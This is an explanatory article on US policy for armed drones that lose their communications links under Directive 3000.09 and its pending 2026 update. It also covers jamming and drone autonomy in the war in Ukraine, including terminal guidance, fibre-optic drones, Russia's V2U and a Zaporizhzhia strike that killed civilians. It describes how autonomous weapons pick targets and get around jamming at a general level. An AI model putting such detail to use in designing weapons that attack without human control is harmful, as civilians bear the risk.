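In November 2012 the Pentagon made a restriction on armed drones that lose their communications links part of standing policy, before any known accident involving such a loss. Nine years earlier, American soldiers in Iraq had improvised a halt by switching Patriot launchers to standby after a mistake killed two airmen. The 2012 restriction is in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the main American rulebook for weapons that can select their own targets. The directive binds the armed services and the rest of the Department of Defense, but it is an internal order, not a law, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. The department made small edits in May 2017 and replaced the directive in January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update.

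### The sentence of 2012

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive let the services buy semi-autonomous weapons through their ordinary procedures. But those carried on or built into unmanned platforms had to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen.

The 2012 halt rule applied only to new targets. Suppose an operator marked a missile launcher and the drone lost its link a minute before impact. The drone could still hit that launcher, but if the launcher had driven away, the drone could not attack a different one it detected in the next field. The directive did not specify whether the drone should then return, circle or destroy itself.

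The condition did not apply to autonomous weapons. If senior officials had approved a weapon that picks its own targets, it could go on picking them without a link. For semi-autonomous weapons, the condition worked more as a requirement for skipping a special review by senior officials than as a ban. It appeared in a list of weapons that could skip the review, and the next paragraph of the directive required the review for semi-autonomous weapons outside the list. A service that wanted its drones to hunt for targets after losing contact could therefore ask for permission.

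The rule also barely constrained the services at the time, because American drones were flying where nobody seriously jammed them and their crews chose the targets. Like the governments that agreed to disarm drifting mines, the Pentagon was giving up something it hardly used. The sentence remained unchanged in the 2017 edition, and the Department of Defense described that year's edits as "administrative".

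### A deletion without a public explanation

The 2023 directive has no such sentence. It mentions failing communications only in the glossary's list of causes of weapon failure.

Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the revision consisted of "clarifications and refinements", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). He said the department released it because it has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes an official who said that AI was likely to play a growing part in military systems. None of these remarks explains why the lost-link sentence was removed.

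Outside experts did not discuss the deletion either. The most detailed comparison of the two texts is *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023). Scharre, who had led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, set out to comment on the most significant changes but did not mention this one. Neither did Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against such weapons and criticised the revision at length. Its staff did ask an official about the deletion of the word "control" from a passage on unauthorised people taking over a weapon. The official answered that the change was "for technical accuracy" and that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgement. That answer does not explain the deletion of the lost-link rule.

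The drafters more likely deleted the sentence because they thought it redundant than because they wanted more room for weapons that work under jamming. They had rewritten the surrounding rules to cover most of the same weapons. A service that wanted a drone to hunt for targets without a link could already seek approval under the old text, so the deletion gained it little. The same revision did loosen the rules for some defensive systems, which fits the second motive. This is an inference from the wording, and no official is known to have confirmed it.

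### Whether the definition has the same effect

Both versions define a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack only what an operator has selected, so a drone that starts looking for new targets when its link fails does not qualify. In 2023 the Department of Defense added that a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously. A service therefore cannot avoid the review by calling a drone semi-autonomous if a lost-link setting makes it look for new targets.

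At the point of approval, then, the two texts lead to similar results:

| Behaviour after the link fails | 2012 and 2017 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A drone finishes attacking a target that an operator chose | Ordinary approval | Ordinary approval |
| A drone attacks the rest of a formation that an operator chose | Ordinary approval, with "specific target group" left undefined | Ordinary approval, but the group must be a discrete one |
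| A semi-autonomous drone begins choosing new targets | Senior approval, because of the lost-link sentence | Senior approval, because the drone now counts as autonomous |
| An approved autonomous weapon keeps choosing targets | No lost-link rule | No lost-link rule |
| A supervised missile defence fires while its supervisor is elsewhere | Senior approval | Ordinary approval |

The newer text is stricter in one respect. The 2012 directive did not define a "specific target group", so a manufacturer could have argued that an operator who selected every tank of a certain model in a valley had selected a group. On that argument, the lost-link rule would have allowed a drone to hunt those tanks one by one. Under the 2023 glossary, a type of vehicle does not count as a group, which rules out this argument. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the revision.

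The newer text is weaker for designing and testing drones. Its definition depends on what people intend a weapon to do, while the 2012 sentence concerned how the weapon behaves when it loses communications. A drone might be meant to strike only one marked truck but, after losing its link, lock onto whichever similar truck is nearest to the marked truck's last known position. Its makers can still call it semi-autonomous because they intended it to hit the marked truck. Under the 2012 sentence, a tester could have cut the link and failed the drone solely for picking the wrong truck.

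A tester working from the 2023 text has to rely on broader duties. Weapons must work against enemies who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures", and designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, including those caused by jamming. A careful tester would probably still reject the drone. But a programme manager who is behind schedule could reply that the error rate is acceptable, and the directive does not settle the disagreement.

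Both versions also classify some missiles with their own seekers as semi-autonomous, even though nobody can communicate with them after launch. These missiles qualify if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets. The definition therefore allows some risk that a weapon without a link will hit something nobody selected. That risk can be large when information about the target is old, as the Navy found with its anti-ship Tomahawk.

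### Limits that work without a link

The 2023 directive still contains a halt rule, but losing a communications link does not trigger it. Weapons must complete their attacks within time, geographic and other limits that match what commanders and operators intend. If a weapon cannot do so, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing.

Under the 2012 text, a weapon that could not finish its attack in time had to terminate it or "seek" an operator's input before continuing. In 2023 the drafters changed "seek" to "obtain". A jammed drone can seek input by transmitting a request, but it cannot obtain input until an answer arrives. Read literally, the newer wording requires such a drone to stop when it reaches its limits. The drafters may have changed the verb for style, since they changed many others, but the stricter meaning is the natural one.

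For example, a commander might send an autonomous drone to look for rocket launchers for 30 minutes inside a square ten kilometres on a side. If an enemy jams its link in the fifth minute, the directive does not require it to stop, so it may search and attack for another 25 minutes. When the time runs out, it must break off, because it can't contact an operator for more time. The commander could also require a working link, in which case the drone would have to stop in the fifth minute. The directive leaves that choice to the commander and the designers.

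The requirement to limit the area was new in 2023, and Scharre concludes that the department can no longer field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. The wording sets no maximum, however, so limits of three days and an entire strait would satisfy it if the commander intended them. The drafters also relaxed the standard of proof. Since 2023, testing and training have had to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will respect their limits, rather than "ensure" it as the 2012 version required.

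Operators must also have clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off. The directive incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show "unintended behavior". An operator's command to deactivate a distant drone, like any stand-down order, cannot reach it once the link is lost. A designer could meet the principle with onboard software that detects a fault and shuts the weapon down, but the directive does not require that method.

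The glossary shows most clearly how much risk the Pentagon will accept. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as reaching the lowest possible risk by "never engaging targets". The Pentagon added this passage in 2023, directly after the list of causes of failure, which includes jamming. Under this definition, designers need not make a drone stop every time it loses its link. Human Rights Watch objects that never engaging may be the right result when a weapon operates without meaningful human control.

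### Senior review and the ways around it

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before it enters service, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon stays within its limits, that its design and planned use account for risks to anything that is not a target, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

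A military service must get a new review if it substantially changes an approved weapon's software, targets or operating environment, or if it expects substantially different enemy countermeasures. The last condition could matter for lost links, because a drone approved on the assumption of light jamming might need a new review before a service could use it against heavy jamming.

The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the review, along with autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming, against equipment. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles from attacks too fast or too numerous for a crew to handle. These weapons may shoot at incoming missiles and other equipment, but not at people. This exemption covers Patriot's automatic mode.

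The 2023 revision of the directive extended the exemption for defences to systems whose supervisor is elsewhere on the network. Breaking Defense pointed out that if the network goes down and nobody is on site, the weapon may still fire. That could save a base if an enemy jams its communications before a missile attack, or kill a friendly crew if the system makes a mistake. However, a defence that can only be switched off over a radio link may not meet the definition of a supervised weapon, and if it doesn't, it would not qualify for the exemption. The directive does not settle which reading is right, and the reviewers who might have settled it will not see a weapon that its military service has classed as exempt.

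Another new exemption covers supervised weapons that defend drones and robotic vehicles against enemy equipment. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work", since almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as protecting the drone. A supply robot with an automatic cannon could fight a tank formation it happened to meet, even though tanks usually have crews and the exemption does not allow the robot to target people.

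In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. Under the 2012 text, the three reviewing officials had to request the waiver together. Since 2023, any one of four officials can request it. The 2012 text also said that a waiver could not remove the legal review, and the 2023 text drops that exception. The services must still have lawyers review their weapons, because a separate part of the directive requires it and the waiver does not cover that part. The rule on ending attacks at set limits still applies for the same reason, but with a waiver, senior officials do not have to check whether the weapon follows it.

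### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which orders national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. The rest of the memorandum doesn't mention jamming or lost links. But the new directive has to be consistent with the memorandum's general policy, which can be used to argue for or against a halt rule.

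Someone who wants to keep a halt rule could cite the requirement that military AI be "controllable". The memorandum defines this as being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a drone whose link has failed, so a built-in limit might be the only way to meet the requirement.

Someone who wants to drop halt rules could cite a different clause, which requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. Anyone with a jammer can disable a drone that stops whenever it loses its link. The clause was probably aimed mainly at suppliers, since it suggests contract terms as a remedy, but it names adversaries too. The memorandum also calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and officials could easily regard a special lost-link test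 as such a barrier.

Some experts want the update to concentrate on definitions. Just Security argued in July that officials and commentators keep conflating different kinds of autonomy, and that the existing definitions need updating rather than replacing. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes counting the software that combines sensor reports and chooses targets as a weapon in its own right. A drone that loses contact receives no new targets from such software if it runs at a headquarters, but jamming may have no effect on the software if it runs on the drone.

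### The dispute with Anthropic

The memorandum followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an American AI company that wanted to restrict the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to a supplier limiting what the armed forces could do. The memorandum tells agencies to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allows waivers of up to a year. Observers largely consider this a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic, according to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

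Anthropic was asking for more than American policy required. No rule says that a person must approve every attack, as Horowitz pointed out in 2025, although officials and commentators often refer to one. Directive 3000.09 allows fully autonomous weapons that pass the review, so a company that wanted to keep its software out of them had to rely on its own contract.

The dispute bears only indirectly on lost communications, because it concerned contract terms on how a buyer may use software, not halt rules that control what a weapon does in flight. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* emphasised that the memorandum bars vendors from disabling deployed systems without approval. The memorandum does not stop the Pentagon from specifying its own halt rules and having contractors build them. But after this dispute, a supplier that proposed a lost-link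 halt on ethical grounds might worry that officials would see the proposal as another attempt to restrict them.

### Questions from Congress

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. He praised the existing directive for ensuring that weapons are limited in area and "allow for termination" (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He warned that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might provoke such an incident so that an ally would expel American forces from its bases.

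Gallego asked Hegseth six questions and wanted answers by 26 June. They covered protection against friendly fire, the risk that adversaries might use incidents to make American forces lose access to allied territory, manipulation of weapons by foreign enemies, harm to civilians in host countries, briefings for allies, and staff assigned to reduce civilian harm. Jamming could come under the question about manipulation, but Gallego did not ask what a weapon should do when its link fails.

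A Senate committee meanwhile approved its own provisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's annual defence bill would write some of the directive's testing requirements into law. The bill would also forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not specify what that judgement involves. The full Senate had not yet taken up the bill when NOTUS reported on it.

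Putting the tests into law would make them harder to remove, because a defense secretary can replace a directive but not a statute. Since the 2023 directive no longer contains the lost-link sentence, the law would include one only if Congress wrote it.

### No new directive in public

The update was still pending when Just Security wrote about it on 24 July, and the September deadline then passed. No updated directive was public by early December 2026, so there is no public evidence of what it would require when a weapon loses its link. The department may have issued one without publishing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive matters, and the armed forces would have good reason to keep lost-link behaviour secret, because an enemy could use that knowledge to plan its jamming.

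The Pentagon has meanwhile moved ahead with the organisation that would buy and build many of these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating, with a nominee for commander due by 7 January. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress passed no legislation.

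The new command would complicate the directive. The 2023 text requires the heads of the military departments, the Special Operations commander and the directors of defence agencies to submit autonomous weapons for senior review. Other combatant commanders must use weapons as approved, but they are not among those who submit them. A command with its own buying powers would have to be added to the list, or officials would have to agree on who would submit its weapons.

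### A real restraint or only paperwork

There is a case that the directive restrains the military. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, reports that some Pentagon leaders saw the 2012 version as a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous systems, although it banned nothing. A review can discourage a programme before anyone applies. Few project managers want to spend a year preparing a case for three of the department's most senior officials, and those officials have reason to be cautious when their names will be on the approval. Some of the directive's rules, including the limits on time and area, also govern the weapon itself and apply whether or not a review takes place.

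Critics of the directive object to what it permits. "The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Horowitz told reporters in 2023, and it does not cover early research and experiments. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots told Breaking Defense that it was "not a policy of self-restraint". Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the 2023 revision was meant to give programme managers a "green light", because they now knew which steps to follow. The policy does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones. Human Rights Watch also complains that nobody has defined the "appropriate" level of human judgement, though much of the policy depends on it.

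The main evidence about the review, which either side can cite, is a Pentagon spokesperson's statement in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense inferred that either no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to need the review or officials had granted waivers. Kahn's account suggests that some managers may also have avoided proposing weapons that would need it. In January 2023 an official declined to tell campaigners whether any weapon had gone through the review since 2019. Without a list of abandoned proposals and waivers, outsiders cannot tell whether a review that nobody had used in seven years was a strong deterrent or irrelevant.

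The paperwork view is the stronger one on lost communications. The 2012 sentence specified how a machine had to behave when its link failed, though a service could seek approval for something else. Since 2023 a weapon's behaviour has depended mostly on how its makers classify it, what the reviewers accept and what limits a commander sets before launch. Those people may well choose to make it stop, but the public directive does not require them to. No service is known to have redesigned or given up a weapon because of the 2012 sentence, so the rule's ten years in force are weak evidence that the American military would accept a lost-link halt that required a sacrifice.

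## Jamming and drone autonomy in Ukraine

The Pentagon wrote its 2012 rule on lost links after years of flying drones over Iraq and Afghanistan, where they faced little jamming. In Ukraine, the Russian and Ukrainian armies jam each other's drones every day. Both rely on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft carrying explosives that a pilot steers by radio while watching video from the nose camera. By mid-2026, drones of all kinds carried out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on each side, according to CSIS. If those drones had stopped attacking whenever they lost their links, each army could have prevented many of the other's strikes by jamming.

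### What jamming cost each side

The best-known estimate of Ukraine's drone losses is about 10,000 a month, published in spring 2023 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. UAS Vision, a drone news site, reported that the number came from three unnamed Ukrainian officers. They had an interest in the figure because Ukraine was asking its allies for equipment. RUSI also counted about one major Russian electronic-warfare system for every 10 kilometres of front, but it did not separate drones lost to jamming from those lost to gunfire, weather or pilot error. James Patton Rogers, a war-studies professor, told Business Insider that the figure of 10,000 was probably too high and that most of the lost drones were cheap commercial models used for surveillance.

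Scaling that estimate up to later years is risky. The Australian Army Research Centre estimates that Ukraine used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025. The 2024 figure looks far too low, because Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones that year, or roughly 160,000 a month. That count comes from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government.

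*Share of Russian drones "lost" due to EW increased to 45%*, a summary of an American analysis by the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform, covers the Shahed-type attack drones and decoys that Russia launched at Ukraine in October and November 2024. "Lost" means that a drone did not reach its intended target. The defenders supplied the counts, and decoys inflate them. Russia sends cheap look-alikes with its attack drones to use up Ukrainian air defences, according to *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025), so it loses little when a decoy goes off course. Most Shaheds also had no pilot. Jamming disrupted their satellite navigation, which is a different problem from cutting an FPV pilot's link to the drone.

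Bondar describes two ways Russian forces jam that link near the front. Portable jammers protect a valuable vehicle or gun by blocking signals within about 200 to 300 metres of it. Larger systems with powerful generators cover wide areas. Ukrainian jammers also often interfere with Ukrainian drones in the same airspace.

### Finishing an attack without the pilot

Terminal guidance works well against the small jammers. The pilot flies the drone to within sight of the target, marks the target on the screen and hands over control while the link still works. The drone then steers itself through the jammed zone. At 100 kilometres an hour, it crosses the last 300 metres in about eleven seconds. Bondar reports that drones in combat could lock on from an average of one kilometre away, which at that speed would leave 36 seconds between the pilot's decision and the explosion.

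Ukrainian manufacturers said the VGI-9 was one of the most widely used systems. Its pilot must enter a PIN code before each mission to activate the targeting function, so that soldiers who capture a drone cannot use it. Nuclear weapons have coded locks for a similar purpose. If the pilot sees jamming building up, they can switch on a "cruise control" that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area, and the drone attacks nothing during that time. After the link returns, the pilot looks for a target and locks on. From then on the drone needs no further commands, though the pilot can make small corrections if the link survives.

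The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a comparable module for about $50 to $100. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot flipped one switch, a red square closed around a moving truck, and the software took over the flying. Janes, a defence publisher, had reported in June 2024 that Ukraine was deploying drones of this general type to reduce the effect of jamming. Russian developers announced serial production of a similar drone, the Tyuvik, in May 2025.

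If jamming cuts the link before the pilot marks a target, a VGI-9 drone has nothing to attack, so losing the link still prevents an attack for most of the flight. Losing the link no longer prevents an attack once the drone locks on to the target the pilot has chosen, just before the jammers near the target take effect.

### How much terminal guidance helped

The usual claim is that guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. It comes from Bondar's study, which is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. At those rates, an army that needed eight or nine drones to destroy a target would need one or two.

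Several people from different military organisations and companies confirmed the numbers to Bondar, but the companies sell the modules and the soldiers wanted more of them. Nobody published a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without guidance. The gain also depends on the pilot. Frontline operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots hit 30 to 50 percent of the time without guidance, so the modules would roughly double their success rate rather than quadruple it. A "hit" meant landing within a "reasonable radius", so a guided drone would probably strike a tank, but not necessarily a part where a small charge could destroy it.

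Others who used the technology thought much less of it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years and in May 2025 called the technology "raw". The manufacturer said the drones had trouble following moving targets and FPV cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away, half the average lock-on distance Bondar reported. Another manufacturer said in 2024 that Russia was jamming along the front line rather than near the target. If a drone loses its link soon after launch, it may never get close enough for the pilot to mark a target, and terminal guidance cannot help.

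Russia had trouble as well. In footage published in January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 loitering munition locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris. A Lancet operator later described a feature called "Ira" that "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. The manufacturer advertised strikes on fast Ukrainian sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person had probably steered the weapon all the way, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

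Both armies kept buying AI guidance, so it very likely helps an average pilot against a jammed target, but the size of the gain is much less certain than the popular figures suggest. Adoption also lagged behind the enthusiasm. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about half of one percent of its production. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Bondar estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. In June 2025, however, the Institute for the Study of War found that neither army was yet using such drones at scale.

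### Paying to keep the pilot

Both armies turned to fibre-optic cable while they waited for the software to improve. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass thread behind it. The thread carries commands out and video back, so a radio jammer has no signal to block. The pilot gets a clear picture until impact and can turn the drone away at the last second if a civilian appears. Russia was the first to use fibre-optic FPV drones, and from mid-2024 Russian crews used them to strike armoured vehicles precisely despite Ukrainian jamming. A year later Ukraine was racing to catch up with Russian production, and a Ukrainian company commander said fibre-optic drones were the priority.

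The cable's length limits the drone's range, commonly to between 10 and 20 kilometres in 2025, so it can't be used to attack a refinery a thousand kilometres away. Each attack also uses up a spool. The spool's weight leaves less capacity for explosives or batteries and makes a small drone harder to manoeuvre. The cable can catch on trees or power lines, and if it breaks, the pilot loses the drone, as when a jammer cuts a radio link. The enemy can also follow the cable back towards the pilot.

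Fibre-optic drones are good evidence that jamming does not force an army to hand decisions to software. Both sides bought these drones, which keep a pilot in contact by cable, and accepted their shorter range. But there is little sign that either side chose them out of concern for human control. The Institute for the Study of War thought Russian developers probably wanted an advantage without waiting for machine vision to mature. In 2024, a pilot with clear video was better than software at finding and hitting targets. If software becomes better than pilots, armies will lose that reason to use fibre.

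Some long-range weapons kept a person involved in other ways. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone reportedly responsible for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flew part of its route by itself, following more than a thousand planned waypoints. According to Bondar, its final approach was still mainly manual in early 2025, even against targets more than 1,250 kilometres away. Ukrainian officials would not explain how the pilot stayed in contact with the drone. Russia produced a version of its cheap foam-and-plywood Molniya drone with a satellite link, reportedly through Starlink.

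### From a marked target to a chosen one

The software can follow a marked target without identifying it. The pilot draws a box around part of the picture. In each new frame, the software finds the patch that looks most like the last one, moves the box there and steers towards it. Tracking fails when the box slides onto something else, as may have happened with the Lancet that hit the debris.

A drone that picks its own target needs software that recognises kinds of objects. Developers train the software on labelled pictures of targets such as tanks and trucks, and it then scores how closely each object in view resembles them. In a supervised system, a person chooses one of the objects the software highlights. Without a person, the drone needs a minimum score for attacking and a rule for choosing between several candidates. An army could make this change with a software update, because the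 camera and computer can stay the same.

A drone that searches for its own targets also makes different mistakes from a pilot who marks one. Suppose a drone scans a district with 200 civilian vehicles and four military ones. If it wrongly labels one percent of the civilian vehicles as military and correctly finds three of the four real targets, two of its five candidates are civilian. Raising the minimum score for labeling a vehicle as military would remove some false targets but also lose some real ones. A pilot who marks a single truck makes mistakes as well, but the pilot's software doesn't have to sort through a whole district.

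ZIR, a Ukrainian drone kit about the size of a bar of soap, can detect infantry, tanks, artillery and civilian cars and minivans from a kilometre away, and can operate by itself for up to three kilometres. Depending on the settings, a drone that recognises a civilian car could avoid it or attack it. ZIR's maker wants a system that finds and attacks targets inside a specified zone without communications. Bondar found in early 2025 that people still decided what such systems would attack.

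Some soldiers who tried AI target recognition still found it unreliable. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see (*Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*). Merlin Hipp, whose German company works with Ukraine, said its software identified Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. The software assigns that score itself, and the score does not show how often the software is right.

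### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched drones from trucks parked deep inside Russia and attacked bombers at several air bases. It said it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that up to 20 aircraft were hit. Pilots flew the drones remotely. According to the SBU, when some drones lost their signal, AI took over and continued along a planned route. The warhead went off automatically when a drone reached its designated target.

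This is the clearest official Ukrainian statement that losing the link led drones to complete an attack instead of halting it. It comes from the attackers, who had reason to impress both Russia and their allies and did not say how many drones finished without a pilot. Kateryna Stepanenko, a Russia researcher at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that Russia afterwards put different paint and tyres on its aircraft to confuse recognition software, which suggests Russian commanders took the claim seriously.

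Even if every detail is right, Spiderweb is a limited precedent. The planners had picked the air bases and the aircraft in advance. Parked bombers are large and stand in the open, and civilians rarely walk among them, so a drone that lost its pilot there was unlikely to encounter anything that would have made the pilot call off the attack. Like Israel's Harpy, the drones operated where mistakes were less likely, so commanders could accept a fail-deadly setting more easily than they could over a town.

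### Russia's V2U

Russia reportedly used a drone that regularly chose its own targets. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, the HUR, published details of the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia was using mainly in the Sumy region. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes the directorate as saying that the drone's key feature was the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets". The V2U navigates by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, so jamming satellite navigation does not stop it.

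The Institute for the Study of War relayed a Ukrainian specialist's description of a Russian drone that closely resembles the V2U and needs no operator to authorise the final strike. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day in test groups of two to six, with coloured wings so that the drones could recognise one another.

Sources disagree about how much control a person could have over Russia's V2U strike drone. Kohanets reported in *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* that operators could take over manually through a Ukrainian mobile-phone SIM card. CSIS later wrote that captured V2Us lacked the communications parts an operator would need, and concluded that Russia had likely fielded a fully autonomous weapon. Russia may have removed the link from later models, or the two accounts may describe different versions. If a V2U had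 the SIM card, an operator could supervise it near a phone mast, but elsewhere it could operate without supervision.

It is also unclear what the V2U was trained to attack. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* therefore considered its navigation more interesting than its targeting. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) described the drone as a significant step only "if these reports are true". In September 2025, Ukrainian media blamed V2Us for injuring people at a market, according to *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents.

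Nearly all of this information comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, who examined the wreckage but also wanted Western governments to stop electronics from reaching Russia. A drone that flies without sending or receiving signals has clearly navigated by itself, but a crew could have chosen its target and loaded the location or a picture before launch. Investigators need to see the software to tell whether the drone chose the target itself.

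### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

Ukrainian investigators say they found such software in 2026. On 6 July, Russian Molniya drones attacked a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Oleksii Svirin, Roman Karpii and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August, and Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) describes it in detail.

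The drone that killed them was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, civilian modules that cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian experts said the module was not encrypted and contained images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of objects the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. They believe the operators sent the drone to a particular gas station and left it to select a target there, such as a propane tank.

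The drone then missed its target. According to The Insider, it failed to get around a building next to the gas station and blew up nearby. So the software apparently did not select the three people who were killed. They died because the drone, which nobody was steering, hit an obstacle on its way to something else at a site a person had chosen. A pilot with a working link might have avoided the building, or might have aimed at the people.

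The physical evidence is better than for the V2U. Reporters saw the wreckage of two drones and photographed the module in each, and Nvidia confirmed what the modules were, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody controlled the drones in flight. The computer is weaker evidence that software chose the target, because a drone also needs one to compare terrain images. That claim depends mostly on the code, which Ukrainian experts examined and described.

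In March 2025, Bondar told Nover in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield. After the strike, Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) also reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

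The strike might not count as autonomous under American policy if the target was the gas station, because an operator selected it and the software only chose where on the site to hit. But if the target was a propane tank, the software selected it from a general type, which the 2023 directive treats as autonomous. The classification matters less to the people living nearby than the fact that nobody could have called the drone back.

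### A Ukrainian test with fewer limits

The swarm of ten drones that killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024 had even less human direction, if its maker's account is right. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the Ukrainian manufacturer, described the test to New Scientist in June 2026. The drones flew to the front in what the company called "Terminator mode", with no video or other link. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead".

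Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that people had chosen the area but not the kind of target, and that the drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered. That could work only where the unit was confident that only enemy soldiers were present. A wounded Ukrainian, a medic or a Russian trying to surrender would have been in as much danger as anyone else there.

Kokhanovskyy's company sells drones, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, but admitting to it carries legal and political risk for a manufacturer. Kokhanovskyy also said the company had not repeated the test. One use in two years of intense fighting does not suggest that the Ukrainian army was desperate for drones that operate without human approval, although other companies may have run their own tests.

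### What Ukrainians say about approval

Ukraine officially maintains that it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without a person. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that the country has backed United Nations resolutions on the human role in the use of force and prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. That prohibition, if taken literally, would be hard to reconcile with the terminal-guidance drones Ukraine has bought. Bondar found in 2025 that Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, so it is unclear exactly which weapons officials are promising not to field.

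Mykhailo Fedorov, who oversaw much of Ukraine's drone programme as a minister, never presented human approval as permanent. Early in 2023 he called fully autonomous weapons the war's "logical and inevitable next step" and thought they might arrive within six months (Dawes, 2023, *Killer robots are the future of warfare*), which proved much too early. In May 2025 he announced a "mothership" that carries two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres and, he said, can find and strike targets by itself. By August 2026 Fedorov, now a former defence minister, was saying that Ukraine's forces were testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets. No deaths from those tests were publicly known.

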